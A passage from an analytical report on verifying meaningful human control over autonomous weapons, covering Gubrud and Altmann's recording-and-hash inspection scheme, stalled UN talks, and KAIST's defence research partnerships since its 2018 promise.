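Gubrud and Altmann wrote their paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so campaigners were familiar with the problem of checking compliance well before 2018. They considered a treaty between states that would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely controlled ones. Some remotely controlled weapons can already find, track and rank targets while waiting for a human "go" signal. They warned that making such a weapon fully autonomous might be as simple as "throwing a (software) switch".

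They concluded that verifying the absence of an autonomous option in software is "virtually impossible", and that states would find the attempt far too intrusive. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, added that even clearly written software can be very hard to interpret, let alone software that someone has deliberately obscured. A clean result would prove little because, as Altmann (2024) observed in *Verification Is Possible*, the owner could upload a different version soon after the inspectors left.

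Their solution is to check whether a human controlled each attack, after it has happened. The scheme works roughly as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A program computes a hash from this recording. A hash is a short code that comes out differently if anyone alters even one bit of the recording, and nobody can reconstruct the recording from it. The army keeps the recording, while a "glass box", a device whose workings are public, stores the hash and the time.
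3. The control station sends the code to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately logs the moment of firing. The command has to come before the shot, and the code's arrival shows that the station and the weapon were in contact.
4. Inspectors from an international organisation collect the codes. If they later have doubts about an attack, or pick it at random, they ask for the recording and compute the hash again. A match shows that nobody has changed it.

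Altmann expects inspectors to wait some months, though probably not much more than a year, before asking for a recording, so that it no longer helps an enemy. Armed forces already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks, and he thinks the extra cost would be negligible.

This would give Walsh's submarine an unusually clear test. If the vessel fired while out of contact, the control station could not have sent it a code for that attack, and inspectors would notice the missing code without knowing anything about the vessel's navigation software. A torpedo is harder to handle because it destroys itself when it hits. Altmann proposes that such weapons send their data back before the attack, but a submerged vessel could not do so by radio. He acknowledges that researchers still have to work out the rules for these weapons.

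The scheme is better at showing that a person gave an order than that the person understood it. An operator who approves every target the computer suggests would still leave a perfect record. Gubrud and Altmann try to prevent this by requiring commanders to have enough information to judge a target "without relying on machine assessment", a very demanding standard for any force that uses AI to sort its sensor data.

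The scheme also remains a design, and Altmann accepts that researchers still need to build the equipment, test it and study how a state might cheat. He quotes the United States' National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". He claims only that human control of particular attacks can be verified, and he agrees with the pessimists that nobody can confirm in advance that a weapon has no autonomous mode.

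### What a university could offer instead

Most of this scheme is useless for checking a laboratory, because a laboratory doesn't carry out attacks. By the time there was an attack to investigate, the armed forces would own the weapon and KAIST's contribution might be ten years old. The recordings could show that an officer had ordered the attack, but not what KAIST's researchers had known or intended when they wrote a component.

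Other measures in the same papers would transfer more easily. Gubrud and Altmann want states to declare the programmes they will have to end, and want national laws to oblige soldiers and citizens to refuse prohibited work and report it. They also expect non-governmental organisations to monitor compliance independently. Gubrud would add routine inspections of the places where engineers develop and test remotely operated or nearly autonomous systems. Gubrud and Altmann also argue that a powerful autonomous weapon would need extensive testing, which is hard to hide on a large scale.

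KAIST could have adopted a modest version of these measures by publishing the title, sponsor and purpose of each defence project, protecting staff who reported a breach, and letting a small outside panel read the contracts in confidence. It could also have asked Hanwha Systems to agree not to use the centre's results in weapons that choose their own targets. These steps would not stop determined cheating, but they would catch the more common problem of a project whose purpose gradually changes. Instead, KAIST took down the web page that listed the centre's four projects.

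The obvious objection to outside checks is military secrecy. No arms company would want foreign professors reading its contracts, and North Korea would be interested in the same information. KAIST and the army might both have accepted a panel of Korean academics with security clearance, but the signatories would then have had to trust the panel.

### The state of the UN talks

A treaty could have provided much of what the 2018 terms lacked. Gubrud and Altmann proposed a convention that would ban developing, testing and using autonomous weapons, and require each state to punish violations under its own law. If South Korea joined, its law against violations would bind Hanwha Systems as well as KAIST.

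States have not begun to negotiate binding rules on AI weapons. A UN conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but without a commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at about two in the morning. Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and they were removed by half past three.

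Løvold blames the two powers, in line with his work for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. But ABC News also reported that the conference decides by consensus, so any single country can block a deal. As a result, there is still no treaty definition to judge Shin's promise by and no international inspectors to check it.

### KAIST's defence work after 2018

KAIST's military research has grown considerably since the boycott. This growth does not breach the promise, because Shin never offered to give up defence work. A project is relevant to the promise if it helps a weapon select and attack people without meaningful human control.

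KAIST was most open in the first few months. According to Jun, Walsh was due to speak at the public forum on 21 June 2018 about the ethical arguments for and against autonomous weapons and about the UN talks. UnBias recorded that the event led to numerous mentions in Korean newspapers. This was public scrutiny, but neither account mentions Walsh visiting the defence centre or seeing its work. KAIST's new ethics subcommittee had no reported power to inspect the centre either.

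The 2020 agreement with Hanwha Systems is only indirectly relevant to the promise. The Asia Business Daily reported that the company would support research at KAIST's graduate school of AI for three years and favour its students for internships and jobs. The two would also jointly test HAiQV, the company's AI platform. The report does not mention a weapon. However, the agreement gave Hanwha Systems a regular supply of KAIST's research and graduates, and Shin's promise did not bind the company.

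Guidance research is closer to weapons. The *Research Center* page of KAIST's aerospace department lists a Theatre Defense Research Center, which opened in 2020 with defence funding to study "guidance and control". Guidance technology steers a missile or aircraft towards a point or target that a human may well have chosen. The centre's other stated aim is research for defence in the upper atmosphere, which suggests interceptors aimed at missiles rather than people. Nothing in this description conflicts with the promise.

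#### Vehicles that steer themselves

In July 2023 KAIST and Hanwha Aerospace opened the Autonomy Hub, a centre for off-road self-driving technology, on the university's campus. Kim (2023), in *Hanwha Aerospace, KAIST to jointly develop off-road self-driving techs*, reported that the hub would help military unmanned vehicles reach their destinations over rough ground without prior information. Its tasks were to recognise the terrain, plan routes and counter radio jamming. Hanwha Aerospace, which made the SGR-A1 sentry gun under its former name, already had an unmanned vehicle, the Arion-SMET, and data from military self-driving.

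This project raises the same problem as the submarine. A vehicle that drives itself could carry supplies, a remotely controlled gun or a gun that picks its own targets. Protection against jamming could strengthen human control by keeping the operator's link open. Kim did not mention any work on selecting targets, so the project as described is compatible with the promise. To check further, someone would need to know what Hanwha Aerospace plans to mount on the vehicles.

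Less information is available about KAIST's marine work. In December 2022, KED Global, the business news site that published Kim's article, ran a headline about an agreement between KAIST, the arms maker LIG Nex1 and the shipbuilder HHI on "unmanned marine system" technology. It is unclear from the headline whether the vessels would carry weapons, but Walsh's question about control under water would apply to any armed submarine among them.

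#### The military on campus

The South Korean army moved its Research Center for Future & Innovation to KAIST in May 2023. *S.Korean Army opens Future & Innovation Research Center at KAIST* (Lee, 2023) reports that it was the first military organisation based in a civilian educational and research institution. The centre's five divisions include one for manned and unmanned systems and another for AI and cyber operations. Korea Aerospace Industries (KAI), an aircraft maker, has also set up an AI and electronic warfare centre with Hanwha Systems at its own facility within KAIST (Chen, *KAI Sets Up Artificial Intelligence-Electronic Warfare Research Center*).

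Neither move breaches the promise, which covers KAIST's own research and not everything on its campus, but both make it harder to apply. If a KAIST professor advises an army engineer in the next building on an armed drone, it is debatable whether KAIST has conducted the research, and Shin's statement contains no rule for deciding.

#### Command systems and the choice of weapons

The project closest to the wording of the promise dates from July 2025, when Hanwha Systems signed a memorandum of understanding on defence AI with more than ten partners, including KAIST, Seoul National University and Naver Cloud. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems Forms Academia-Industry Partnership for "Sovereign AI" Development*, the company planned to start with an AI model for air defence and to build systems that analyse threats in real time and help commanders choose which weapons to use.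 Shin had left command and decision systems of this kind out of his description of the 2018 centre.

"Decision support" implies that a person still decides, so the plan as reported does not contradict the promise. How much that person really decides would depend on details the report doesn't give, such as whether an officer has two minutes and the raw radar picture or five seconds and one recommended weapon. In the second case, the officer will probably accept the recommendation. The type of target also matters. Gubrud and Altmann would exempt some supervised defences against incoming missiles and shells but would never allow autonomous attacks on people, and an air-defence system may also have to deal with crewed aircraft. Outsiders are unlikely to see much of KAIST's work, because the Asia Business Daily did not specify its share and Hanwha Systems gave the risk of leaking confidential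 information as a reason for using Korean models.

KAIST also has a part in the defence ministry's newest plans. *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (Jhoo, 2026) reported that the ministry opened the first of five planned AI hubs in October 2026. KAIST is to support a hub in Daejeon for agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out a series of steps by themselves. A hub in southern Seoul will handle automated target recognition for the air force, and a third will handle command and control. Formally, this keeps KAIST away from the most sensitive work, but the ministry also intends to expand joint research across all five hubs, and agentic AI could be useful in any of them.

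#### What became of the centre and the promise

The coverage of these later partnerships does not mention the 2018 centre, Walsh or the other signatories. It is therefore unclear whether the centre still exists or ever finished its four tasks. If the signatories monitored KAIST, they do not seem to have published any findings.

KAIST has also changed presidents. Lee Kwang-hyung held the post by July 2023, when he attended the opening of the Autonomy Hub, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*. Nothing in the reports of that event or of the later agreements indicates that he renewed or withdrew Shin's assurance. Shin made the promise in the university's name, so it should have outlasted his presidency, but outsiders can't tell whether KAIST's present leaders consider themselves bound by it. They could answer that in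 one sentence without disclosing anything about a weapon.
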